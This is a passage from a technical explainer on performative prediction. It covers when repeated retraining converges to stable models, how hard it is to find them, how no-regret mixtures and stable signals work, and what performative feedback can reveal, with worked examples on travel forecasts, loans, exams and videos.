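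Strong convexity matters more in repeated retraining than in ordinary supervised learning, where it only makes training faster. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that in each round of retraining, the improvement on the existing data has to outweigh the damage from the shift that the new model causes. This damage can grow with the square of the change in the parameters, and strong convexity guarantees an improvement that also grows with the square.

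A developer can't easily change ε, but can raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters, which is called regularisation. Perdomo and colleagues suggest this for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. The penalty can also bring ρ below 1, but it can make the resulting forecast inaccurate. On the second route, if the service adds 0.5 × forecast² to its squared loss, γ rises from 2 to 3 and ρ falls to 0.8, so retraining converges to a forecast that is stable for the penalised loss. But that forecast is 14.8 minutes, and the journey then takes 22.2.

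### Gradient steps

The theorem assumes that the developer finds the exact best fit in each round. In repeated gradient descent, the developer instead takes one step downhill on the current data and deploys the result:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η E_{z∼D(θ_t)}[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)]

where η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues could prove that this converges only for smaller values of ε. Even with tiny steps, they needed ε to be below γ/(β + γ), which is 0.5 instead of 1 when β and γ are equal. They left open whether the difference was real. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was not. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ρ is below 1, provided that the stable model isn't at the edge of the permitted range.

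Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a geometric explanation, which they credit to Drusvyatskiy and Xiao. Suppose the current model is at distance d from the stable one. The ideal gradient, computed on the stable model's data, has length at least γd. The gradient on the current data differs from it by at most εβd. If ρ is below 1, this difference is shorter than the ideal gradient, so the two gradients are less than 90° apart and each step goes at least partly in the right direction. The difference also shrinks to zero as the model approaches the stable one. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao used this to extend known convergence results for many other training algorithms to performative prediction.

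For ρ of 1 or more, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example with a self-fulfilling forecast in which gradient descent fails for every choice of step sizes. Smaller steps do make the second travel-time forecast converge, which otherwise overshoots. If the service moves only halfway from its old forecast to the last observed time, it announces 20, 18, 18.2 and then 18.18, which is the stable value to two decimal places.

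### Samples and deployments

A real developer also sees only a sample of the data. In their first analysis, Perdomo and colleagues required enough samples for the observed distribution to be within εδ of the true one in Wasserstein distance, where δ is how close the developer wants to get to the stable model. The number of samples needed per round then grows in proportion to 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where m is the total number of features and outcomes in each record. With ten features, one outcome and εδ = 0.1, this is 100 billion records, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The analysis also required ρ to be below one half. Both requirements come from the method of proof, which has the developer estimate the entire distribution, although training uses only the gradient.

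Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided the exponential growth by analysing stochastic gradient descent, in which the developer takes a small step after each individual record. They had to assume that the noise in these steps is bounded. The developer must also choose when to deploy the updated parameters, which wouldn't affect the data if the distribution were fixed. Under greedy deployment, the developer releases the model after every update. Under lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before releasing the result. On the travel-time route, a greedy service would release a new forecasting model after each day's journey, and a lazy one would collect several days of traffic data first.

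Both methods converge if ρ is below 1. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k updates, as it would without feedback. But feedback replaces the strong convexity γ in the usual bound with γ − εβ, which equals γ(1 − ρ), and the bound is inversely proportional to the square of this term. When k is large, the bound at ρ = 0.9 therefore guarantees a given accuracy only after about 100 times as many updates as without feedback.

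In lazy deployment, the developer chooses α and collects about k^α records after the k-th deployment. To bring the expected squared distance down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ records and 1/δ deployments. Lazy deployment needs about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and slightly more than 1/δ^((1+α)/α) records. The table applies these formulas to δ = 0.0001 without constants, so it shows only how the numbers of deployments and records scale.

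| Method | Deployments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

If α is large, lazy deployment avoids many deployments but needs a moderate number of extra records. This is often worthwhile, because releasing a model is technically demanding and forces users to adapt to it.

Because these are upper bounds, they can't show which method is faster in a given case. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran both on an artificial problem in which the developer estimates an average that moves with the estimate. Greedy deployment was faster under weak feedback, and lazy deployment was faster under strong feedback. When feedback is strong, the greedy method makes little progress per update, but the lazy method's updates between releases are unaffected because the data don't change until the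 next release. Schedules with a small α progressed faster at first, but those with a large α did better in the long run.

### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set on Kaggle, chosen so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Each record has ten features, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Applicants can alter three of them: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The bank predicts default using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This model converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

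In this case of strategic classification, each applicant wants a low score θ · x and pays a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changing her features from x to x′. Her best response is to shift the features she can alter against the bank's weights:

x′_S = x_S − εθ_S

where S stands for the three alterable features. If the bank replaces θ with another model, each applicant's features move by ε times the change in these three weights, so the sensitivity of the map is at most ε. The researchers treated the records as the entire population, which removed sampling error.

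Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, a large ε made the model jump back and forth. Gradient descent behaved similarly but converged more slowly. Of the values of ε tested for retraining, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition. For gradient descent, no tested value met the stricter condition available at the time, but the runs with small ε still converged.

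The experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues on the same simulator shows how conservative the theorem's condition can be. They calculated that ρ is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.011. At ε = 0.001, greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment, as in the artificial problem. At ε = 100, about 9,000 times the threshold, and with step sizes they had partly tuned by hand, lazy deployment clearly outperformed greedy deployment. They located the stable model by retraining until the model stopped changing, so full retraining apparently converged even at ε = 100.

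If the bank gives a feature a weight of 0.1, applicants at ε = 0.01 shift it by a thousandth of a standard deviation. The theorem therefore covers this bank only if its applicants hardly react. One likely reason is that γ is defined as a minimum curvature that the loss must have on every single record. The logistic loss on one record is flat in every direction that leaves that applicant's score unchanged, so only the penalty's curvature, 0.054, counts towards γ. But retraining minimises the average loss over thousands of different applicants, which curves more than this in many directions.

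### Reactions to predictions instead of parameters

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. The simplification that people react to the exact parameters is also unrealistic for neural networks. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the predictions, so applicants would have no reason to react. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore let the distribution depend on the predictions instead. They measure the distance between two models by the root mean square difference between their predictions, ‖f_θ − f_θ′‖, on data from before any deployment. Convexity is then easy to obtain, because the squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction for any kind of model.

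In exchange, they need a stricter limit on the data:

χ²(D(f_θ′), D(f_θ)) ≤ K‖f_θ − f_θ′‖²

The χ² divergence is the sum, over every kind of case, of the squared change in frequency divided by the old frequency. In the earlier credit card example, the shares of applicants with one card and with two both start at one half and change by a quarter, so the divergence is 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25. If the applicants who moved had gone to five cards instead, the divergence would be infinite, because nobody held five cards before. Even the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues generally violates this limit, because its applicants shift by small amounts to feature values that were not in the data.

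Retraining converges to unique predictions if √(CK)M/γ is below 1, where γ measures the curvature of the loss as a function of the prediction, M is its steepest slope, and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become when a model is deployed. The result requires that the average of any two available models is also available, which is not true of networks of a fixed size. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for the squared loss: if the ratio is below one half, retraining ends up near a stable model, and it gets nearer as the network becomes more flexible.

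They also show why the Wasserstein distance doesn't work in this setting. Suppose a model multiplies a single feature by a/ε, with a between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves the feature to εa. If ε is small, the feature hardly moves, but the model multiplies it by a very large number. If the best prediction is always 3.75, the next model has a′ = 3.75/a, so retraining from a = 1.5 gives 2.5, then 1.5, and so on forever.

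For their experiment, Mofakhami and colleagues invented a reaction that satisfies their conditions. The bank rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the model's prediction plus a constant r, and a rejected applicant replaces the features she can change with those of another randomly chosen applicant. The ratio is then (1 − r)/r, so the main theorem applies if r is above 0.5, and the version for networks applies if r is above about 0.67. They trained a small network with six hidden units on the Kaggle data and found that retraining converged at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, as predicted. The theorems don't cover the other two values they tried, 0.1 and 0.4.

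At r = 0.7, however, the bank rejects at least 70% of applicants of every kind, so the predictions can change the rejection rate by at most 30 percentage points. The guarantee now covers neural networks, but in this example it still holds only where the model has a limited effect. The researchers' interpretation is that the stable model relies less on the alterable features because random replacement has weakened their link to default.

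When a model isn't convex in its parameters and the developer works with those parameters directly, the goal has to be weaker. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that stochastic methods can then be expected to reach only a point where the gradient on the model's own data is close to zero. That point may not be the best fit to those data.

### Reusing data from earlier rounds

Ordinary retraining uses only data from the latest model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied whether older data can help. They first proved that the original analysis cannot be improved, because for some problems that satisfy the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, the error of ordinary retraining shrinks no faster than in proportion to ρᵗ. They also proved a matching bound for the approach based on predictions, after removing the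 constant C from its condition.

The developer can also train on a weighted mixture of the data from all rounds so far, which doesn't change which models are stable. In the approach based on predictions, training on equal parts of the last two rounds guarantees convergence when the ratio is below 2/√3 (about 1.155) rather than below 1. This comparison is exact only if C is close to 1, meaning that deployment doesn't make any kind of case much rarer.

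Mixing can help on the second travel-time route. If the service announces the average of the last two rounds' travel times, its forecasts after 20 and 16 are 18.4, 19.4, 17.3 and 18.0, and they converge to 18.2. Ordinary retraining on this route alternates between forecasts that are too high and too low, so their effects partly cancel in the average. When a forecast is self-fulfilling, the errors stay on the same side and don't cancel. If the actual time is 9 + 0.5 × forecast, ordinary retraining halves the error in each round, while averaging two rounds eventually leaves 64% of it in each round. A developer who doesn't know the direction of the feedback therefore can't be sure that including older data will speed up convergence.

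Khorsandi and colleagues tested mixtures on the Kaggle data with applicants who replace their features after a rejection. They measured how much a model's loss changed when its deployment shifted the data, averaging over 500 runs. Using two rounds instead of one nearly halved this change, especially early on, and additional rounds reduced it by smaller and smaller amounts. Time and memory per round grew in proportion to the number of rounds used. This measure somewhat favours mixing, because a developer who trains on a large stock of old data changes the model less in each round, and a smaller change shifts the data less, whether or not the model is close to a stable one.

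For some problems that satisfy the 2020 conditions, the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to (ρ/2)ᵗ, however the developer weights the earlier rounds.

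## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem doesn't cover the side road that is full when the forecast is below 1/2 and empty otherwise. This road has no stable forecast, and as Perdomo and colleagues pointed out in 2020, retraining with squared loss alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Smaller steps only bring the forecasts closer to 1/2, which isn't stable because it leaves the road empty.

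No finite sensitivity ε allows such a jump, since two forecasts on either side of 1/2 can be arbitrarily close and still produce loads that are 1 apart.

### Decisions made at a cutoff

Jumps like this can arise when someone acts on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. A doctor may treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, and a school may help only students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. Two students with nearly identical records and predictions can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and their chances of graduating then differ because only one gets help. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin as a real example.

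They conclude that such cutoffs make the distribution map discontinuous. This seems too general. If the students' predictions are spread out, a slight change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, as with the loan applicants earlier. The map jumps if many people share exactly the same prediction, as the drivers do, or if a model sorts everyone into a few risk groups.

Even without a jump, outcomes can respond too strongly for the convergence theorem to apply. Suppose help raises a student's chance of graduating by 20 percentage points, and half of all students have predictions spread evenly across a five-point band around the cutoff. If a new model raises every prediction by one point, 10% of all students lose their help and the graduation rate falls by two points. The outcomes move twice as far as the predictions, so the influence ratio ρ is at least 2.

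### Why a stable model can be hard to find

If the response is strong but has no jumps, a stable model still exists under the mild conditions given earlier. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, often because of a fixed-point theorem such as Brouwer's. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No known algorithm solves PPAD-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

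The proof translates known hard problems into retraining problems. With the loss ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, the best fit to a single data point z is θ = z. If deploying θ produces the data point g(θ), retraining simply applies g, and a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and for a small number λ let

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

The functions g and T have the same fixed points, because g(θ) = θ exactly when T(θ) = θ. Since g(θ) is mostly a copy of θ, ρ exceeds 1 by at most λ times the steepness of T. A smaller λ brings ρ closer to 1, but the developer then needs a more accurate answer. This is because if retraining moves a model by a distance e, T moves it by e/λ, which can be large even if e is small.

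The problem remains hard when the loss is squared, the response is affine (a linear function plus a constant) and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. For an accuracy of 0.001, it is already hard for problems with ρ no higher than about 1.07. Without limits on the parameters, the developer could find the stable model by solving a system of linear equations. With the limits, each parameter may end up at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3ᵈ possible combinations for d parameters.

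If a developer can learn how the data respond only by deploying models and retraining, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if the developer accepts a fixed error. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD.

Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that works when ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the required accuracy. They also cite a 2025 result by Diakonikolas that allows an excess proportional to the accuracy, but with a running time that grows faster as the accuracy improves.

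The hardness result means that no efficient algorithm is likely to work for every distribution map with ρ slightly above 1. It doesn't show that ordinary cases are hard, because the maps in the proof were built to encode other difficult problems. The travel-time route where the actual time is 40 − 1.2 × forecast has ρ = 1.2, yet a service that moves its forecast only halfway toward the latest actual time in each round soon finds the stable forecast. For any single forecast between 0 and 1 with a continuous response, the service can check whether the outcome is above or below the forecast and halve the remaining range each time, which narrows it to about a thousandth after ten deployments.

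Strategic classification may also be easier than the general problem. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is hard when the deployer also sets the cost of altering features, for instance through audits. They left the standard version open but suspect that it is easier.

### Choosing at random among past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the missing stable model and the hardness result by relaxing the goal. They let the deployer choose at random among several models. A random choice μ is a stable mixture if, for every model θ′,

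E_{θ∼μ}[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E_{θ∼μ}[DPR(θ, θ′)]

A school district would do this by drawing a model at random from the mixture for each prediction. The student responds to the drawn model's prediction, not to the mixture. If the mixture is stable, no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled records, so the district has no reason to retrain.

To find such a mixture, Farina and Perdomo use online learning, in which a learner chooses a model θ_t in each round t and then sees a loss function ℓ_t. The regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

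Regret_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ_t ℓ_t(θ)

An algorithm has no regret if Regret_T/T is guaranteed to approach zero, or fall below it, as T grows, whatever the loss functions are. The guarantee must hold even against an opponent who sees θ_t before choosing ℓ_t. This makes the algorithm suitable for performative prediction, where the data depend on how people respond to θ_t, because the guarantee covers any response they could make.

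In each round, let z_t be a record drawn from D(θ_t) and let ℓ_t(θ) = ℓ(z_t; θ). Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform random choice among θ_1, …, θ_T is then a stable mixture, up to an error of Regret_T/T. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed model θ\*. Let A_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ\*) be the observed difference in loss in round t, and let Ā_t = DPR(θ_t, θ_t) − DPR(θ_t, θ\*) be the expected difference. The mixture's average disadvantage against θ\* is

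(1/T) Σ_t Ā_t = (1/T) Σ_t (Ā_t − A_t) + (1/T) Σ_t A_t

The first sum on the right contains only sampling noise. The earlier rounds determine θ_t before the population produces z_t, so each term has mean zero given those rounds. The terms therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has mean zero. The second sum is at most Regret_T, by the definition of regret. The argument requires no assumptions about D, so the population may respond in any way, even discontinuously.

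The simplest no-regret algorithm for a strongly convex loss is to retrain on all past data. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. For losses that are merely convex, gradient descent with shrinking steps has regret proportional to √T. A more elaborate method achieves logarithmic regret for squared and logistic losses that include no penalty on large weights. The convergence theorem for ordinary retraining does not cover these unpenalized losses.

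### The side road with a long memory

On the side road, a service that retrains on all past data announces the average of all loads so far. The table starts from a forecast of 1.

| Round | Forecast | Load | Average load so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/2 |

The road still alternates between empty and full, but the forecasts approach 1/2. The forecast is exactly 1/2 in every second round, when the road is empty, and slightly lower in the other rounds, when the road is full. The best fixed forecast for these loads is 1/2, with an average squared error of 0.25. The service's average squared error exceeds this by 0.30 after 6 rounds, by 0.025 after 100 and by 0.003 after 1,000.

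Using all past data is essential here. Ordinary retraining, which uses only the latest data, alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 and is wrong by 1 every time. Choosing randomly between these two forecasts gives an average squared error of 1, while a fixed forecast of 1/2 would have had a squared error of 0.25 on the same loads. This mixture is therefore far from stable.

The mixture on the side road gets closer to stable with each pair of rounds but never becomes exactly stable. Any forecast that leaves the road full is below 1/2 and has a squared error above 0.25. A mixture that includes such forecasts therefore has an average error above 0.25, while some fixed forecast always has an error of 0.25 or less on the resulting loads. A mixture without such forecasts always leaves the road empty, so a forecast of 0 would be better.

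The theorem also requires a no-regret algorithm, which in practice usually means that the loss must be convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example with a non-convex loss where no mixture comes close to being stable. The loss is 1 − (z − θ)², with forecasts between 0 and 1, so it is lower when the forecast is farther from the outcome. If the outcome always equals the deployed forecast, then for any mixture, some fixed forecast has a loss at least 1/4 lower. Like the convergence theorem, the general guarantee therefore doesn't cover neural networks.

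### Stability without a low risk

On the side road, the mixture's risk approaches 0.25, which is also the lowest performative risk of any single forecast. Stable mixtures don't do this well in every example. A single stable model counts as a stable mixture, and in some earlier examples the stable model had the highest performative risk of all. In one of them, exam results depended on a meaningless label only because the forecasts did. If the school in that example retrained on all its past data, its models would gradually approach the one with the highest risk.

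Regret doesn't reveal this problem. It compares the deployed models with alternatives on the data that the deployed models produced, so it leaves out what the deployer could have gained by steering.

Randomising also has practical drawbacks. A bank that used a stable mixture might charge two identical applicants different interest rates because it randomly drew a different model for each. The guarantee applies to the mixture, so the bank would lose it by keeping only the latest model.

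### Fewer deployments

The no-regret approach may need many deployments. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number with a cutting-plane algorithm, which repeatedly rules out part of the range of possible models. After deploying a model, the developer computes the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data. Any alternative that fits these data better must lie on the downhill side of the deployed model, so the search continues there. Once the remaining region is tiny, every alternative does at most slightly better than at least one deployed model on the data that model produced. A linear program then finds weights for the deployed models so that no alternative does more than slightly better than the mixture, on average, across the data those models produced.

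On the side road, the algorithm could start with a forecast of 1/2. The road is empty, so lower forecasts would fit better, and the algorithm next deploys 1/4. This forecast fills the road, so the algorithm moves up to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on. The tenth forecast is 511/1024. An equal mixture of this forecast and 1/2 is stable up to an error of about 0.0005. A service that retrained on all past data would need more than 7,000 rounds to reach the same error, partly because the uniform mixture includes its poor early forecasts.

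In general, the number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to d log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. The algorithm can still need many records, about d/e² in total, or d/e if the loss is strongly convex. This trade-off suits a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release only a few dozen models a year.

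They also show that the developer doesn't need to randomise when ρ is at most 1. Averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture, weighted as in the mixture, gives a single stable model. This requires a slightly stricter form of stability, which the algorithm provides. Averaging works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. For instance, if a journey takes 36 − forecast minutes, ordinary retraining from a forecast of 20 alternates between 16 and 20 forever, while averaging a mixture from the algorithm gives a forecast close to the stable value of 18.

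### Retraining and stable signals

The theorem on mixtures holds for every distribution map, but it reveals little about what the models in the mixture will predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets a more specific answer by assuming a particular form of response. If the deployed model makes the forecast f(x) for an item with features x, the average outcome is

s(x) + b × f(x)

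The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model, and b is the feedback coefficient. On a video platform, s could be the time visitors would spend on a video because of its quality. b is positive because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predicted watch time.

Hardt adds a penalty to the squared loss, so that retraining minimises the average of (y − f(x))² + δf(x)². For each item, the minimum is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. The update is therefore

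next forecast = (s + b × forecast)/(1 + δ)

Retraining leaves a forecast of s/(1 + δ − b) unchanged. From any other starting point, each round multiplies the distance to this value by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge, however strong the feedback is. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data, but here the penalty would be needed even with unlimited data.

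Suppose s = 1 and b = 1.5, with all times in minutes. Without a penalty, the forecasts run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, they run 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and approach 2. For a better video with s = 2, the limit is 4. The forecasts are proportional to the stable signal s, so the platform ranks the videos by quality, even though its own influence on watch time is stronger than quality's.

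Capping the forecasts would also stop their growth, but the model would no longer distinguish the better video from the worse one. If the platform allowed no forecast above 10 minutes, both forecasts would soon reach 10. The actual watch times would then be 16 and 17 minutes, so 10 would be the best permitted forecast for each video, and the model would be stable.

The penalised forecasts are not calibrated, meaning that they don't match the average outcomes. When the forecast is 2 minutes, visitors watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. At the limit, the average outcome is always (1 + δ) times the forecast. The platform can't fix this by announcing 4 minutes instead, because the watch time would then rise to 7 minutes.

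The limit is also not a stable model for the original loss, since a developer who dropped the penalty and retrained would get a forecast of 4. The formal stable point of the original loss is s/(1 − b) = −2, because 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, but watch time can't be negative. This stable point also reverses the ranking, because the better video would have a forecast of −4. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that developers who add a penalty to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful stable points. In this example, the only stable point of the original loss is meaningless, and the penalised limit is more useful for ranking.

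When only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its forecasts after each round to keep their overall size constant. Hardt proves that this works for any positive b, even if the developer doesn't know b. The error is the angle φ between the list of forecasts and the list of stable signals. If the signal has overall strength 1 and the rescaled forecasts have size 1, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(1 + b), which is 0.6 for b = 1.5. Five rounds then reduce an angle of 90° to less than 9°. The proof covers every starting point except the exact opposite of the signal.

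A linear response with b above 1 can't hold everywhere if forecasts and outcomes must both lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Hardt therefore shows that the same update applies to logistic regression if the forecast is in log-odds and the log-odds of the outcome equal s + b × forecast.

### Measuring the feedback by retraining twice

If s and b stay the same from round to round, the developer can calculate both from two rounds of retraining. The stable signal drops out when one update is subtracted from the next:

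next change in forecast = b/(1 + δ) × last change in forecast

In the example with δ = 1, the forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 0.875 change by 0.5 and then by 0.375. The ratio of these changes is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 2 gives b = 1.5. The first update then gives s = 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 = 1. The method also works when the forecasts don't converge. Without a penalty, for example, they change by 1 and then by 1.5, which gives b = 1.5 directly. But the forecasts must change between rounds, so a developer learns nothing about b by retraining a model whose forecasts have stopped changing.

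The claim that retraining preserves the ranking depends on b being the same for every item. This is doubtful for a video platform, because prominent placement probably matters more for an unknown video than for one that visitors search for by name. Suppose the unknown video has s = 1 and b = 1.5, and the famous one has s = 1.5 and b = 0.5. With δ = 1, the unknown video's forecast again approaches 2, but the famous video's approaches 1.5/(2 − 0.5) = 1. The platform ends up ranking the worse video first because that video's watch time responds more strongly to the forecast.

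Two rounds of retraining can reveal this problem. If b were the same for both videos, the ratio between successive changes in their forecasts would be too. The famous video's forecasts are 0, 0.75 and 0.94, so its ratio is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the unknown video. Hardt shows that the developer can recover both values of b and both stable signals by applying the calculation to each item separately. The platform could then rank the videos by s. But this requires accurate averages for every item, and random errors badly distort the ratio if the forecasts change only slightly.

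The calculation also fails if the environment changes between rounds. Suppose there is no penalty and b is 1.5, but a holiday raises s from 1 to 1.2 after the first round. The forecasts are then 0, 1 and 2.7, and the developer would calculate b = 1.7, mistaking part of the holiday's effect for feedback. Retraining is more robust to such changes. As long as the feedback stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin, the influence of the starting point still fades, and if s and b settle, so do the forecasts.

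Videos also compete for attention, so a higher forecast for one may reduce the watch time of another. Hardt allows for this by replacing b with a matrix that describes how each forecast affects each outcome. Retraining still converges under a suitable condition on the matrix, but the developer can no longer work out all of its entries from two rounds. That takes about as many different changes in the forecasts as there are videos, or as many as there are parameters if the model is linear.

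### Several deployers at once

The same kind of matrix describes several deployers who influence each other's data. A set of models is stable if each one is the best fit to the data they jointly produce. Suppose four navigation services forecast the same journey, which takes 40 − 0.3 × the sum of their forecasts. If only one service retrained, its forecast would soon settle, because its own feedback coefficient is −0.3. But if all four start at 20 minutes and retrain at the same time, the journey takes 40 − 1.2 × their common forecast, and the forecasts diverge as they did for the single service on the second travel-time route.

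Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, define a matrix in which each entry is an upper bound on how far one deployer's next model can move when another deployer's current model moves by one unit. They prove that simultaneous retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which repeated multiplication by the matrix eventually enlarges or shrinks a disturbance. For the four services, every entry is 0.3, so the spectral radius is 1.2.

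An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues combines the deployers' individual influence ratios by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which ignores who influences whom. If nine deployers form a ring in which each affects only the next, with an entry of 0.5, this older measure can be 1.5, which guarantees nothing, while the spectral radius is 0.5. Outside the range of such guarantees, the dynamics can become very irregular. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that when several learners predict the same outcome and update too aggressively, their models can go from stable to unstable and even become chaotic in the formal mathematical sense.

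Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem on mixtures to any number of deployers, with no limit on how strongly they influence each other. Suppose every deployer uses a no-regret algorithm. If one past round is then chosen at random and all deployers use their models from that round, the result is stable, so no deployer could have achieved a lower average loss with a single fixed model. If the four navigation services each announce the average of all past travel times, their successive forecasts are 20, 16, 18.4, 18.24 and 18.21, approaching the stable value of 18.18.

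Mahrous and Di Pietro are more pessimistic about spectral radii above 1. They construct cases in which deployers who see only their own data accumulate excess losses in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever algorithm they use. These cases last for a limited number of rounds, which grows as the spectral radius gets closer to 1. Their main standard is also stricter than regret, because it compares each model with the best response to that round's data, while regret compares them all with one fixed model.

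## What data from a new deployment can and cannot reveal

A school that retrains its exam model ranks the candidate models by their loss on records collected while the current model was in use. Whether this comparison can reveal a mistake depends on what the school observes and what it is mistaken about.

### Fixed data, bandit feedback and performative feedback

A developer with a fixed dataset collects records once and tests every later model on them. These records can refute beliefs about the people they describe, such as the belief that past marks don't predict exam results, but not beliefs about how people react to a model deployed later. A fixed learned score has the same limits. For example, a platform might train a model once to predict how viewers rate videos, then use its predictions in place of new ratings. If the model overrates a certain type of video, the platform will promote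 more and more videos of that type, and viewers' reactions won't lower the score because it is fixed.

Under bandit feedback, a developer observes only the score of the option it tried. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about the others. A school in this position learns only the average loss of the model it deployed. A high average loss would show that the model predicts poorly, but the school has no records on which to test another model.

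Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that developers usually see more than the deployed model's own risk. Under performative feedback, they observe samples of the data that the deployed model produced, and because they know the loss function, they can score every other model on those samples. In the table of decoupled risks described earlier, each deployment fills a whole row under performative feedback but only one diagonal cell under bandit feedback. A full row can show that the deployed model is not stable, but it cannot show that the model is not optimal.

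The next table shows the difference for the exam example with μ = b = 0.2. The school has records from before forecasts began and has now deployed the stable model.

| Model | θ | Loss on the old records | Loss on the stable model's records | Loss if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any forecasts | 0.200 | 0.2100 | 0.1900 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.2278 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |
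| Most extreme | 0.500 | 0.3000 | 0.2500 | 0.2000 |

With fixed data, the school knows only the first column of losses. With bandit feedback, it learns only the stable model's loss, 0.1875. With performative feedback, it learns the whole second column, in which the optimal model looks worse than the stable one. More records of the same kind would only make the school more confident in this ranking. To find out that the optimal model's loss would be 0.1833, the school has to deploy that model or learn how students react to different forecasts.

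If students did not react to forecasts, the last two columns would be identical. A school with performative feedback could then identify the best model from a single deployment, apart from sampling error, while a school with bandit feedback would still have to try models one by one.

### Does retraining on fresh data correct a model?

The case for regular retraining is that fresh data corrects a model's mistakes. This argument needs four premises.

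When a deployed model changes people's behavior, the new records show how people behave under that model if they have finished adjusting to it and the developer observes everyone's outcome. A bank doesn't observe everyone's outcome, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The argument also requires enough records to rank the models reliably. Having too few is an ordinary sample-size problem, which collecting more data solves.

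Next, the model with the lowest loss on these records must also have the lowest loss after deployment. In the exam example, this condition fails whichever model the school starts from. A school using the stable model would reject the optimal one, and a school using the optimal model would replace it with a worse one.

Finally, the loss must include everything that matters. The squared loss in the exam example doesn't count how many students fail.

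Each premise can fail on its own, and each failure leaves a different error in the model. The literature on performative prediction does not use the classification below, which is an interpretation of the results described so far.

| Error | Example | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit to current data | The model fitted before any forecasts is wrong by 4 percentage points once deployed | Reduces the error to 0.8 points after one round and 0.16 after two |
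| Sampling error | With 100 records, the fitted θ is typically off by about 0.04 | Reduces it only if the developer uses more records |
| Gap between stable and optimal | The stable model's loss is higher by 0.0042 | Doesn't close the gap, and opens it if the school starts from the optimal model |
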